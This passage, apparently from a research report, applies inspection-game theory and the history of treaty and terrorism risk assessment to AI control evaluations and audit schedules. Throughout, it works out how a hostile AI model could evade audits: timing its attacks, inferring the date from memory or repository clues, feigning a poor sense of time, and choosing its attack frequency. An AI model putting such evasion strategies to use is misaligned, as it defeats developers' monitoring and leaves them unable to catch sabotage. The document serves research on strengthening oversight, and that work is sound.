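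Foster had another objection to a quota of three. He told the Soviet negotiators in 1963 that the United States would have to keep one inspection almost until the end of the year, which left only two for the rest of it (*Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, Foreign Relations of the United States). The game gives limited support to such a reserve. When b is 0, the inspector should inspect each event with a probability equal to the inspections left divided by the events left, so the three may well run out early. On average, 10.5 of the 45 events would come after the last inspection. A higher penalty favours holding inspections back, but only slightly with these numbers. Raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of inspecting the first event from 6.7% to 6.5%.

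### When the length of the deployment matters

Auditing 2 out of 100 code changes gives the same loss against one attack as auditing 20 out of 1,000, because the share audited is the same. With b = 0 the loss is 0.98 in both cases (1 − 2/100 = 1 − 20/1,000), and with b = 1 it is 0.96. A developer who promises to audit a constant share of changes can extend the deployment from a day to a year without changing the loss, as long as the adversary attacks only once in the whole period.

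An adversary who attacks as often as possible does better in the longer game. With b = 0 and a reward of 1 for each success, its expected number of successes is

(n − m) / (m + 1)

This comes to 98/3 = 32.7 for two audits in 100 changes and 980/21 = 46.7 for 20 in 1,000. The formula holds because the m audits divide the n − m unaudited changes into m + 1 stretches, some possibly empty, which all have the same average length under random selection. An adversary who attacks from the start until an audit catches it succeeds on every change in the first stretch, and one who waits for the audits to run out and then attacks every time succeeds on every change in the last, so both strategies yield the same number of successful attacks on average.

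The longer game favours the adversary because the chance of an audit rises more slowly during a run of unaudited changes. After 50 changes without an audit, a company with two audits per 100 changes has both left for the remaining 50, so the next change has a 4% chance of being audited. A company with 20 audits per 1,000 changes has all 20 left for the remaining 950, so the chance is 2.1%. The advantage levels off in longer deployments. Over 90 days, with 1,800 audits for 90,000 changes, the expected number of successes is 49.0, and it never exceeds 49 in a deployment of any length if 2% of changes are audited.

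The length of the deployment matters far more if the audit budget is a fixed number rather than a share of changes. Suppose the company has a budget of 20 audits and the deployment grows from 1,000 changes to 2,000. The chance that a single attack succeeds rises from 98% to 99%, and the expected number of successes for a persistent adversary doubles from 46.7 to 94.3. Readers can't work out the expected number of successes from a safety claim that gives the number of audits but not the number of changes, or the share of changes audited but not the number of attacks it allows for.

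These totals also depend on the stopping rule. Von Stengel's game ends at the first detected violation, but he notes that in several earlier models, including one by Kuhn, the game continues after a detection. If auditors only block the attack they find, and the adversary faces no penalty, it can attack with every change. It then succeeds 98 times in the shorter game and 980 times in the longer one. If the first detection ends the deployment, those figures fall to 32.7 and 46.7.

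But none of this helps a developer who counts a single successful attack as failure. When the first detection ends the deployment, the adversary's first attempt either succeeds or ends the game, so planning more attempts can't raise its chance of succeeding at least once, which is 98% in both games for any k. The expected number of successes is the better measure when harm adds up, as with stolen files, and the probability of at least one success is better when the first would be a catastrophe.

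### Why the schedule can ignore the number of attacks

If the inspector does not inspect, the next period starts with k − 1 intended violations if the inspectee violated and k if it obeyed. The inspector cannot tell which happened, but working backwards through the table assumes that the inspector knows. That assumption would make the solution useless if the best inspection schedule depended on k.

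The best probability of inspecting, s(n−1, m−1) / s(n,m), does not depend on k, so the inspector can use it without knowing k. Dresher had computed values for his two versions but not the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel thinks that Dresher would have noticed they were identical if he had computed them. For b = 0 the reason is easy to see, because the inspector selects periods at random and one random selection works against any number of violations. For other penalties, von Stengel offers no intuitive explanation and regards the algebra as the best explanation available.

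The result holds only under a condition on payoffs, given in his Theorem 2. When k violations remain, let r_k be the reward at stake and f(k) the penalty for getting caught. The schedule is independent of k if and only if the penalty is proportional to the reward, so that f(k) = b × r_k for some constant b. The theorem covers games in which the inspectee's payoff depends only on how many violations succeed and whether the inspector ever catches one.

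A game with two periods and one inspection shows what goes wrong otherwise. Making the inspectee indifferent between obeying and violating in the first period requires an inspection probability of

1 / (2 + f(k)/r_k)

Suppose that a company, after catching one attack, searches the model's past work and removes every flaw the model planted earlier. Each successful attack is worth 1, and a model that is caught loses its earlier successes. A model with no earlier successes has none to lose, so f is 0 and the best probability of an audit is 1/2. A model with one hidden flaw in place would lose it, so f is 1 and the best probability is 1/3. The auditors can't tell which probability to use, because they don't know whether an earlier attack got past them.

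The condition can also fail when rewards are unequal. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the theft that completes a bomb is the most valuable. A model smuggling out a large file in pieces might similarly value the last piece at 10 and each earlier piece at 1. With a fixed penalty of 1 for getting caught, the best audit probability in the two-period game is 1/3 before an earlier piece and 48% before the last. If the penalty were zero for every piece, the ratio would be constant and the schedule would again be the same for all of them. Setting b = 0 therefore gives a schedule that works without knowledge of past attacks, but only by assuming that a caught adversary loses nothing except the chance to attack again.

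### What the game leaves out

In Dresher's game, all periods look alike until the inspector inspects one. In an AI evaluation, a monitor's noisy suspicion scores can guide audits, and with the idealised monitor from the previous section, a 2% audit budget catches 48% of attacks. If each attack independently faced that chance of detection, an adversary who kept attacking would succeed about once, on average, before first being caught, compared with 49 times under random audits in a long deployment. The game's figures are therefore close to what a company would get if its monitor stopped working.

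The test-ban officials also planned to use evidence to choose which events to inspect. Keeny expected additional seismic data to at least halve the number of suspicious events. If the data reduced 70 unidentified events to 35, and a secret test was still among them, ten inspections would have a 29% chance of catching it, instead of 14%. He added that the Soviets would not know how much the inspectors could learn from American intelligence, and that this uncertainty was itself a deterrent.

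Audits that miss attacks raise the adversary's expected number of successes. If auditors recognise only 70% of the attacks they read, an adversary who attacks with every change can expect 45.8 successes instead of 32.7 in the 100-change game, and 67.1 instead of 46.7 in the 1,000-change game, assuming the company still selects changes at random. The game does not include false alarms, because inspecting honest work only uses up an inspection.

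Inspection theorists later took up missed violations and false alarms. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the work of 1961 to 1968 as strong on game theory and lighter on measurement uncertainty, which became central once researchers turned to safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, cover versions of Dresher's game with missed violations for any number of inspections, and versions with both missed violations and false alarms for a single inspection. They also treat the choice of an acceptable false-alarm rate as a separate problem.

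The number of copies is the hardest feature to fit in. A company may run hundreds of copies of one model at once and has to divide its audits among them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies a similar choice, in which one inspector divides effort between two inspectees and inspections can miss violations. The inspector should spread the effort over both if each extra unit adds less to detection than the one before, and concentrate it on one inspectee picked at random if each adds more. The idealised monitor's curve has diminishing returns, so an even split works better. With 40 audits for two copies that each write 1,000 changes, an even split catches 48% of attacks, while putting all 40 on one copy catches 60% of that copy's attacks and none of the other's, an average of 30%.

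Copies can also attack at the same time, while von Stengel's game allows at most one violation per period and can end before the next period. With 1,000 changes and 20 audits, a persistent adversary in that game succeeds 46.7 times on average, because the first detection stops it. If 1,000 copies each submit one sabotaged change in the same minute, and the changes take effect before anyone reads them, perfect auditors who read 20 will find 20 attacks, but the other 980 will already have succeeded.

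## Spending inspections early or spreading them out

The inspectee in Dresher's game always knows which period it is in and how many inspections remain. An AI model with no memory of previous tasks may know neither. The audit schedule that works best when the model doesn't know the current period is useless if it does.

### The same ten inspections on two schedules

Take 100 periods, 10 inspections and a violator that has a 5% chance of acting in each period. As in Dresher's game, inspections never miss. Under upfront auditing, the inspector checks periods 1 to 10 and catches the first violation if it falls in one of them, which has a probability of

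1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

Under random auditing, the inspector picks 10 of the 100 periods at random and catches the first violation about 10% of the time, which is the share of periods inspected.

Upfront auditing does better because a first violation is more likely to come early than late. It has a 5% chance of coming in period 1, a 3.2% chance in period 10, and only a 0.03% chance in period 100, because the violator would first have to hold off 99 times in a row.

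Upfront and random auditing both inspect ten periods, each with a 5% chance of containing a violation, so both have a 40% chance of catching the violator eventually. But three-quarters of the violators that random auditing catches have already succeeded at least once. If the first detection ends the deployment, the violator succeeds 2.7 times on average under upfront auditing and 3.5 times under random auditing. If the inspector only blocks the violations it finds and the deployment continues, the average is 4.5 under both schedules.

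In the running example, upfront auditing would use up the 90-day budget of 1,800 audits in less than two days. At half an hour per audit, this takes 900 hours, the same as auditing 20 changes a day for 90 days, but the company would need more than sixty full-time auditors at once, or a model that works more slowly at first. If the model attacks in one out of every 100 changes, upfront auditing catches the first attack almost every time, while random auditing catches it 2% of the time. If the model attacks once in 90 days on average, upfront auditing catches the first attack 2% of the time and random auditing 1.3%.

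One would expect a capable adversary to attack with a fixed probability if it cannot tell how far through the tasks it is. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that an agent acting alone never strictly needs to randomise if it remembers everything it has learned, but may have to if it forgets. A model that sees 100 similar tasks and remembers none of them cannot choose to attack only on the 37th, because whatever rule it follows applies to every task. If it always attacks, upfront auditing catches it at once, and if it never attacks, it achieves nothing.

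The AI's best response to upfront auditing is to violate with a probability of about 2.5% in each period. The defender then catches the first violation 22% of the time, and no violation occurs another 8% of the time, so the defender does well in 30% of deployments. In a toy model of a long deployment with a 1% audit budget, auditing early raises the defender's chance of doing well from 1% to about 5.5% if the AI cannot tell what time it is.

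### When the violator can tell the time

Under upfront auditing, a violator that knows the schedule and the current period stays idle for the ten inspected periods, acts in the eleventh and is never caught. Random auditing catches it 10% of the time, whichever period it chooses in advance. The violator could instead count the inspections and act after the tenth, but 10% of the time the tenth comes in period 100, the last one, and leaves it no safe period.

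| Schedule | First violation caught if the violator cannot tell the time | Violator stopped if it can tell the time |
|---|---|---|
| Periods 1 to 10 | 40% | 0% |
| Ten periods drawn from all 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Periods 1 to 5, then five drawn from the other 95 | 27% | 5% |

Inspection records can also make a violator look harmless. In one version of von Stengel's game, the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule. The inspectee's best reply is to obey while any inspections remain and then violate as often as it intends, so no inspection would find a violation.

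A violator can exploit upfront auditing with only a rough idea of which period it is in. Suppose that in each period it gets a hint about whether it is in the first ten. If the hint indicates a later period, it acts with a 5% chance; otherwise, it doesn't act. If each hint is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the violator has a 1% chance of acting in each of the first ten periods. Upfront auditing then catches its first violation 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than random auditing does. If the hints are right 90% of the time, this falls to 4.9%.

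Upfront auditing still has some value when hints are imperfect. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a related problem, in which a developer tests an AI system and hides whether each task is a test or real work. It finds that testing can still screen out a misaligned system that has partial information about which tasks are tests.

### One inspection in twenty stages

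Inspecting early can also be right against an opponent who knows what day it is. *On the inspection game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis, 1998) solves a version of Dresher's game in which a smuggler may act at every stage. It illustrates this family of games with a man who has truckloads of toxic waste to get rid of. Each day he can dispose of one truckload legally at a cost of q, between 0 and 1, or dump it in the river for free. If the inspector is watching when he dumps, he loses 1 but can dump again the next day.

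With 20 truckloads, 20 days, one inspection and q = ½, the inspector should use the inspection on the first day with probability ½. If it doesn't, it should inspect on the second day with probability ½, and so on, so there is a 97% chance that the inspector has used the inspection by the end of the fifth day. Ferguson and Melolidakis remark that this goes against the maxim "The threat is more powerful than the execution". By contrast, under von Stengel's payoffs with b = 0, an inspector with one inspection in 20 periods should use it in the first period with probability only 1/20.

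The difference comes from how catching a violation affects the rest of the game. In both games, the inspector picks the probability of inspection that makes the other side indifferent between breaking the rules now and obeying. A smuggler who dumps a load saves ½ if the inspector isn't watching and loses 1 instead of ½ if the inspector is. His later payoffs are the same whether he dumps or obeys, because they depend only on whether the inspector still has an inspection left. The possible gain and the possible loss are therefore equal, so he is indifferent when the chance of inspection is ½.

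Von Stengel's game ends when the inspectee is caught violating. Suppose the inspectee wants to violate as often as possible. If it violates in the first period, it gains one violation when there is no inspection. When there is one, it loses the 19 violations it could have committed freely afterwards if it had waited. It is therefore indifferent between violating and waiting when the chance of a first-period inspection is 1 in 20.

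The penalty for getting caught hardly matters here. When q = ½, the smuggler loses as much from being caught as he gains from a successful dump. This corresponds to b = 1, for which von Stengel's formula gives 1 in 21. Ferguson and Melolidakis's basic game, where the smuggler can act only once, also gives 1 in 21 for q = ½. So the chance of inspection rises to one half only when the smuggler can act repeatedly and continue after being caught.

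The two mistakes differ greatly in how much they hurt the inspector. If the inspector in the waste-dumping game chose its one inspection day uniformly at random, it would win 0.975 on average against the smuggler's best reply, instead of almost exactly 1. If an inspector in von Stengel's game used its inspection on the first day half the time, an inspectee intending one violation could wait for the inspection to pass and succeed nearly every time, compared with 95% of the time if the day were chosen uniformly at random. The smuggler result therefore gives little support for auditing early when a company shuts the model down after the first detected attack.

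Ferguson and Melolidakis also cover the case where the smuggler has to act, by setting q = 1. With one illegal act, 100 stages and 10 inspections, the inspector catches him 10% of the time, the same as for random auditing in the table. The smuggler gains nothing by watching when the inspections happen.

### Evidence about what the model knows

An evaluator who reports a 40% catch rate for upfront auditing is also making a claim about what the model knows. The easiest part of that claim to check is what the company tells the model. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps gave its Claude models the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to those prompts did not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Even if nobody tells the model the date, it may learn it from its work. A software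 repository usually stores the date of every change, and an agent that can run commands can read the computer's clock.

Without such clues, models seem poor at working out the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to follow instructions put the current year within one year of the end of their training data. A guess tied to the training data doesn't help a model tell the first day of a deployment from the last.

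But asking a model for the date may not settle the matter. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different year in the prompt, the model's answer followed it in 94.6% of cases. They also inferred the year from verb tense, by checking whether the model continued phrases such as "In 1960 there" with "was" or "will". The year inferred from tense followed the prompt in only 1.7% of cases. The experiments used fairly small open models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

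Models also misjudge how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's typical estimate before a task was about six times the true duration. After multi-step tasks that had run for ten minutes, the older GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds. Garikaparthi attributes these errors to models observing text without direct access to elapsed time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to allow for the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool.

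This is weak support for upfront auditing, because a model that misjudges ten minutes can still read a date. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and a hostile model could hide a good sense of time by deliberately giving wrong answers.

A more informative test would vary the clues and measure how behaviour changes. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) did this with pairs of AI agents negotiating a job offer against a deadline of four to six minutes. Some pairs knew only the total time, and others were also told the time left at every turn. The updates changed the outcomes, which suggests that agents without them often failed to keep track of the time left.

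A red team could use the same design by telling the model playing the adversary that audits stop after period 10, then giving it only ordinary work in some runs and ordinary work plus the period number in others. If its attacks avoid the first ten periods equally well in both, the model can infer the time from the work alone.

Evaluators could also train a separate classifier to sort logged tasks into early and late. If it were right about 80% of the time on both kinds, the earlier calculation suggests that upfront auditing would no longer have an advantage. If the classifier failed, that would be weaker evidence that the deployed model can't tell early tasks from late ones, because the model might detect differences that the classifier missed.

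### Memory across sessions

The strongest objection to upfront auditing is that developers are giving models memories. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session on the company's hosted agent service starts afresh by default, but that customers can attach a store of documents that carries information between sessions, including "prior mistakes". If auditors' rejections go into such a store, the model can count them. Even if the entries have no dates, the store grows over time, so its size can give the model a rough idea of how long the deployment has run.

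Customers have good reasons to turn memory on. Rijo (2026), in *Agent memory*, reports that memory improved results on Anthropic's internal agent evaluation by 39%. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits it with speeding up document checks by 30%. The first figure comes from the developer's own test and the second from a testimonial. OpenAI, Meta and Google also now offer or plan agents that keep working after a session ends, according to Shivam in *Chatbots to always-on AI*.

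Some of these memories are designed to keep track of time. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *“늘 하던대로 할까요?”···‘기억’으로 옮겨간 AI 모델 경쟁* describes an OpenAI memory feature, released in June 2026, that accounts for elapsed time. If a user asks about holiday plans in June, the system treats the holiday as past in July.

Memory also threatens ordinary safety testing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that tests in simulated environments require an agent to forget whether it has been in one before. A company could leave memory off for the copies that do the most dangerous work, but it would lose some performance and still have to remove dates from the work.

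How confident the company must be depends on the catch rates. With those in the table, upfront auditing has the best average only if the chance that the model can tell the time is below about 72%. Random auditing is best above 78%, and the split schedule is slightly better than both in between. An evaluator who follows the usual convention of assuming the worst about the adversary would ignore these averages and choose the audit periods at random.

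## How often the adversary attacks: the dispute over US bioterrorism risk assessment

Upfront auditing caught 40% of violators who had a 5% chance of acting in each period, and 22% of those who had a 2.5% chance. Nobody measured either frequency. An evaluator can assume a frequency, work out which one would suit the adversary best, or try to estimate it from past behaviour. American risk analysts argued over the same options for several years after the US government's first assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006.

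### A probability for every decision

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 pathogens and toxins by the deaths expected from their deliberate release. It borrowed its method, the event tree, from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. An event tree shows what could happen at each stage and gives every branch a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events, and multiplying that chance by the expected deaths gives the path's contribution to the risk.

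The department's tree had 17 stages. The first stage covered how often terrorists attempted attacks, with four possible rates. Later stages covered what they chose to attack and how, whether the authorities stopped them, and whether they struck again after a success. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), a chapter from a review DHS had requested, explains that the tree treated both sides' decisions as random events, with probabilities that experts had supplied in advance.

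This works for a reactor, because a worn valve fails at about the same rate whether or not the engineers have installed a spare. But terrorists who learn of a new defence may attack something else, or wait. The council's committee pointed out that if a discovery completely changed the estimated death toll from one pathogen, the terrorists in the DHS model would be exactly as likely to choose it as before. The committee concluded that the probabilities of an adversary's choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

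The model also held the rate of attempts constant. The committee thought that any detected attack, even a failed one, would almost surely invalidate that rate, and that analysts would then have to re-estimate many of the probabilities and start again.

It found an error in the stage for repeat attacks, too. Suppose that terrorists have succeeded once and that each further attack gets through with probability λ, until one fails. The expected number of successes, counting the first, is

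1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

DHS had used 1 + λ / (1 + λ)² instead. The committee illustrated the error with λ = 0.9, without claiming that DHS had used that value. The correct answer is then 10, but the DHS formula gives 1.25, and a replacement that the department's contractor offered in 2007 gives 91. The model multiplied the deaths from a single attack by the formula's result, so the error carried through to the estimated risk.

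Readers could not recover the absolute risk from the assessment because DHS had divided every result by the total. A measure that cut the expected deaths from every pathogen by two-thirds would have left each published figure unchanged. The committee recommended reporting absolute risk and removing the stages for attack frequency and repeat attacks. It also advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected the faults.

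### What the experts may have allowed for

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) insisted that the experts had taken the terrorists' intelligence into account, because they had discussed the terrorists' objectives and how they made decisions before giving probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had accepted at a 2007 meeting that experts could do this. An expert who thinks that terrorists avoid well-guarded targets will give those targets a low probability, which then reflects adaptation even though it is an input to the model.

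That is a reasonable argument for using the probabilities as a forecast under the defences that existed when the experts gave them. But officials wanted to know where to spend money, and spending changes the defences. Unless the experts meet again to consider each proposal, officials can't use their estimates to predict how terrorists would respond to it.

DHS also criticized the committee's alternative, a model in which terrorists always choose the most damaging option. It argued that this amounts to worst-case planning and that real terrorists do not know which option is most damaging. Even the US government, after a decade of work on the subject, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. DHS said a realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and nobody had data on those. The committee had itself described its approach as conservative. The disagreement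 was partly about whether DHS needed a forecast of what terrorists would do or an estimate of how much harm they could cause if they chose the most damaging option.

DHS conceded one of the alleged mathematical errors and said it had not affected the results. It added that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. This is some evidence that the rankings were robust to the choice of method. If both methods relied on the same judgements of what terrorists would do, it is weaker evidence that those judgements were right.

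### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The wider argument concerned a formula that DHS used well beyond bioterrorism:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods based on this formula can be a poor guide to dividing a security budget. One of Cox's objections is that the formula does not account for correlations between its factors. Brown and Cox (2011) repeat this objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

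For example, suppose a burglar tries warehouse A on half of all nights. A guard who never misses anyone is on duty there half the time, so average vulnerability is 50% and the formula gives a 25% chance of a burglary per night. At warehouse B, the burglar comes on 60% of nights and succeeds 60% of the time, which gives 36%. The formula therefore ranks B as riskier, but if the burglar visits A only when the guard is away, he succeeds there on 50% of nights, making A the riskier warehouse.

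The formula would give the right answer if vulnerability meant the chance of success at the times the attacker chooses to attack, but nobody can measure that without knowing how the attacker chooses. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. If the defences stay the same and the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% each day, an attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance of at least 80% succeeds 90% of the time, after an average of five days. One who waits for at least 98% succeeds 99% of the time, after an average of 50 days.

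*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the established approach. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Brown had sat on the committee that criticised it. As Brown and Cox quote them, Ezell and colleagues regarded expected loss as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They saw no fundamental difference between the probability of a terrorist's action and that of a flood, since both depend on what the analyst knows at the time.

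Although an analyst can put a probability on what another person will do, Brown and Cox argue that an attacker, unlike a flood, can read the analysis and respond to it. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the list and always picks the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have zero probability. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the defenders rank as most likely to succeed. That ranking would come true even if the experts had chosen it at random.

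Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the attacker may also know something the defender doesn't. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut that loss to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each of the two. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender spends the whole budget on protection against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and switch to A. In that case, protecting against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

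Neither side won outright. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework" for risk. This is less strict than requiring risk to be the product of the three, because a function allows the threat to depend on the vulnerability.

### Letting the adversary choose

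The committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, developed an alternative in which the attacker's choice is an output of the model. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009), the defender invests in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender then responds. Technical success, detection and consequences remain uncertain. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends a shorter version, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

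An invented example shows how much this can change an estimate. An attack on target A would cause 100 units of damage and an attack on target B would cause 60. Experts put the probability of an attack at 70% for A and 30% for B, so expected damage is 88. The defender has a measure that would cut the damage at A to 20. If the experts' probabilities are held fixed, the measure reduces expected damage to 32, an improvement of 56. But an attacker who picks the more damaging target would cause 100 without the measure and 60 with it, by switching to B, so the improvement is only 40. If the defender protected B instead, fixed probabilities would still show an improvement, but this attacker would still attack A and cause 100.

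The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes how to convert the DHS tree in this way. Analysts replace each terrorist decision with the option that maximises expected damage, and keep probabilities for chance events. They also remove attack frequency. The result is the expected damage *if* terrorists attack, much as a control evaluation estimates the chance of harm if the model is hostile. The committee did not think any one of its proposed models would necessarily be enough.

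Later work tried to address DHS's complaint that real attackers lack perfect information. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) describes a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge between attacker and defender. The defender must instead assign probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, so the model of the attacker's decision again depends on expert judgement.

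### Where a control evaluation gets its frequency

If evaluators fix the frequency in advance, say at ten attacks in 90 days, others can easily reproduce the result. But the number of attacks then stays the same when the company changes its safeguards. Suppose auditors only block the attacks they find, and the company doubles its audits from 20 to 40 a day. With the idealised monitor, the detection rate rises from 48% to 60%, and ten attacks produce 4.0 successes on average instead of 5.2. But a model that needs five successes can cancel the improvement by making 12.5 attacks on average instead of 9.6.

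When the red team chooses the frequency, each frequency it tries is one more attack strategy, and measured safety is the lowest result among them. DHS's objection applies here too, because a real model might be unable to work out its best frequency. The control researchers who needed specialised chips for that calculation knew this. But the objection has less force against a control evaluation than it had against the committee, because an evaluation that assumes hostility does not forecast what the model will do, and a frequency too favourable to the adversary makes the safety figure too low rather than too high.

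An adversary can also choose when to attack, as Brown and Cox's patient attacker does. *Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* (2026) found that adversaries who chose their timing lowered measured safety by 20 to 28 percentage points at a 1% audit budget. The paper describes these reductions as upper bounds on the effect.

A developer could instead estimate the attack frequency from logs of its model's behaviour, much as DHS argued that its experts could draw on intelligence about what terrorists actually did. But the developer can count only the attacks that someone noticed. At a detection rate of 48%, ten detected attacks suggest about 21 attempts. If auditors detect no attacks, the model may never attack, or they may be unable to catch it.

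Past attacks can also be a poor guide to the effect of a new safeguard. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks by elite and ordinary attackers. The elite succeeded 50% of the time with type A attacks and 91% with type B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Because the elite carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks, the pooled success rates were 46% for A and 11% for B. A defender who relied on the pooled rates would strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushed both groups to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A company that pooled the logs of a strong AI model and a weak one could make the same mistake.

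### What follows a detected attack

Evaluators must set a stopping rule before they can convert an attack frequency into a probability of harm, however they arrived at that frequency. In a simple example, auditors have a 50% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others.

If one undetected attack is enough to cause the harm and the first detection ends the deployment, the chance of harm is 50%. As in the inspection game, planning more attacks doesn't help. If the harm requires five undetected attacks, perhaps because the model has to smuggle out a file in five pieces, the chance of getting past the auditors five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or 3%. But if a detection only blocks that attack, a model that makes five attempts and needs one success has a 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% chance of causing harm.

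The table gives the chance of harm for other numbers of planned attacks.

| Attacks planned | Detection ends deployment; one success needed | Detection ends deployment; five successes needed | Detection only blocks; one success needed | Detection only blocks; five successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

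If detection ends the deployment, planning more attacks than the harm requires doesn't raise the model's chance of causing it. But if detection only blocks the attack, a model that makes enough attempts will almost certainly cause the harm, even if that takes five successful attacks.

A very low attack frequency does reduce the risk under the stricter rule, because the model may never attack. If it attacks at random, once every 90 days on average, there is a 37% chance that it makes no attempt in a 90-day deployment, and the chance of harm falls from 50% to 32%. Counting this reduction credits the safeguards for the model's restraint, which a hostile model has no reason to show.

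The assumed frequency can change which of two companies looks safer. Suppose one company catches half of all attacks and shuts the model down after the first detection, while the other catches 80% and blocks those attacks but keeps the model running. If one successful attack is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm at the first company is 50% however many times the model tries to attack. At the second, it is 20% with one attack, 49% with three and 67% with five. An evaluator who assumed a single attack would recommend the second company, even though the first is safer against an adversary that keeps attacking.

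"The deployment ends" also needs a definition. Suppose auditors review each day's work in the evening, before the company releases any of it, and the model is shut down if they find an attack. If each attack has an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, a model that makes ten attacks in a day has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one past the auditors. If the company releases everything the auditors did not flag, the model does best by attacking as often as it can. If the company discards the whole day's work after a single detection, all ten attacks must escape notice, which has a 0.1% chance. The model would do far better to attack once and succeed half the time. An evaluator who fixed the frequency at ten attacks a day would report that the second policy was 99.9% safe, but a model free to choose its own frequency could reduce that to 50%.

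## Who moves last: treaty inspectors and airport patrols

Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use in three periods, and a violator will break the rules in exactly one of them. An inspection in that period always catches the violation. If the violator sees the schedule before choosing its period, it avoids the inspection and always succeeds. If it knows only that the inspector will pick a period at random with equal chances, it succeeds two times in three. If the inspector learns which period the violator has chosen, the violation never succeeds.

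With the same inspection budget and the same violator, the success rate can therefore be 100%, 67% or 0%, depending only on the order of moves.

### Four solution concepts

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the maximin strategy is the one with the best worst-case result. Suppose an inspector checks the first, second or third period with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A violator who knows this picks the second or third period, and the inspector catches it 25% of the time. Equal probabilities raise this to 33%, the highest rate possible, so they are the inspector's maximin strategy.

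A minimax strategy holds the opponent's best possible result as low as it can. In the three-period game this also means equal chances, because whatever the violator gains, the inspector loses. Minimax and maximin strategies can differ when one side's gain is not the other's equal loss. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker values all three equally, but the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker, depending on the target. The minimax strategy guards each target a third of the time. The maximin strategy guards them with chances of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the defender expects the same gain wherever the attacker goes.

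A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If the violator always chose the second period, the inspector would always inspect then, and the violator would do better by switching to another period. In the three-period game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both sides to choose a period at random, with each period equally likely.

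In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and picks its best response. The Stackelberg solution is the commitment that leaves the leader best off. An inspector who has to announce the odds should announce equal chances.

All four concepts give the inspector the same odds here. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers two-player games with finitely many actions in which one side's gain is the other's loss (zero-sum games). In the three-period game, an inspector who chooses each period with equal chances ensures that no violator succeeds more than 67% of the time. A violator who does the same succeeds at least 67% of the time against any inspector. Because these two guarantees are equal, neither side gains by seeing the other's odds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that a rock-paper-scissors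 player shouldn't commit to rock but loses nothing by announcing equal odds of all three.

In a zero-sum game where the random draws stay secret, the defender does no worse when the red team moves last. This is a little surprising, since evaluators usually regard letting the red team go last as a pessimistic assumption. The order of moves matters when one of the theorem's conditions fails.

### When announcing the odds helps the inspector

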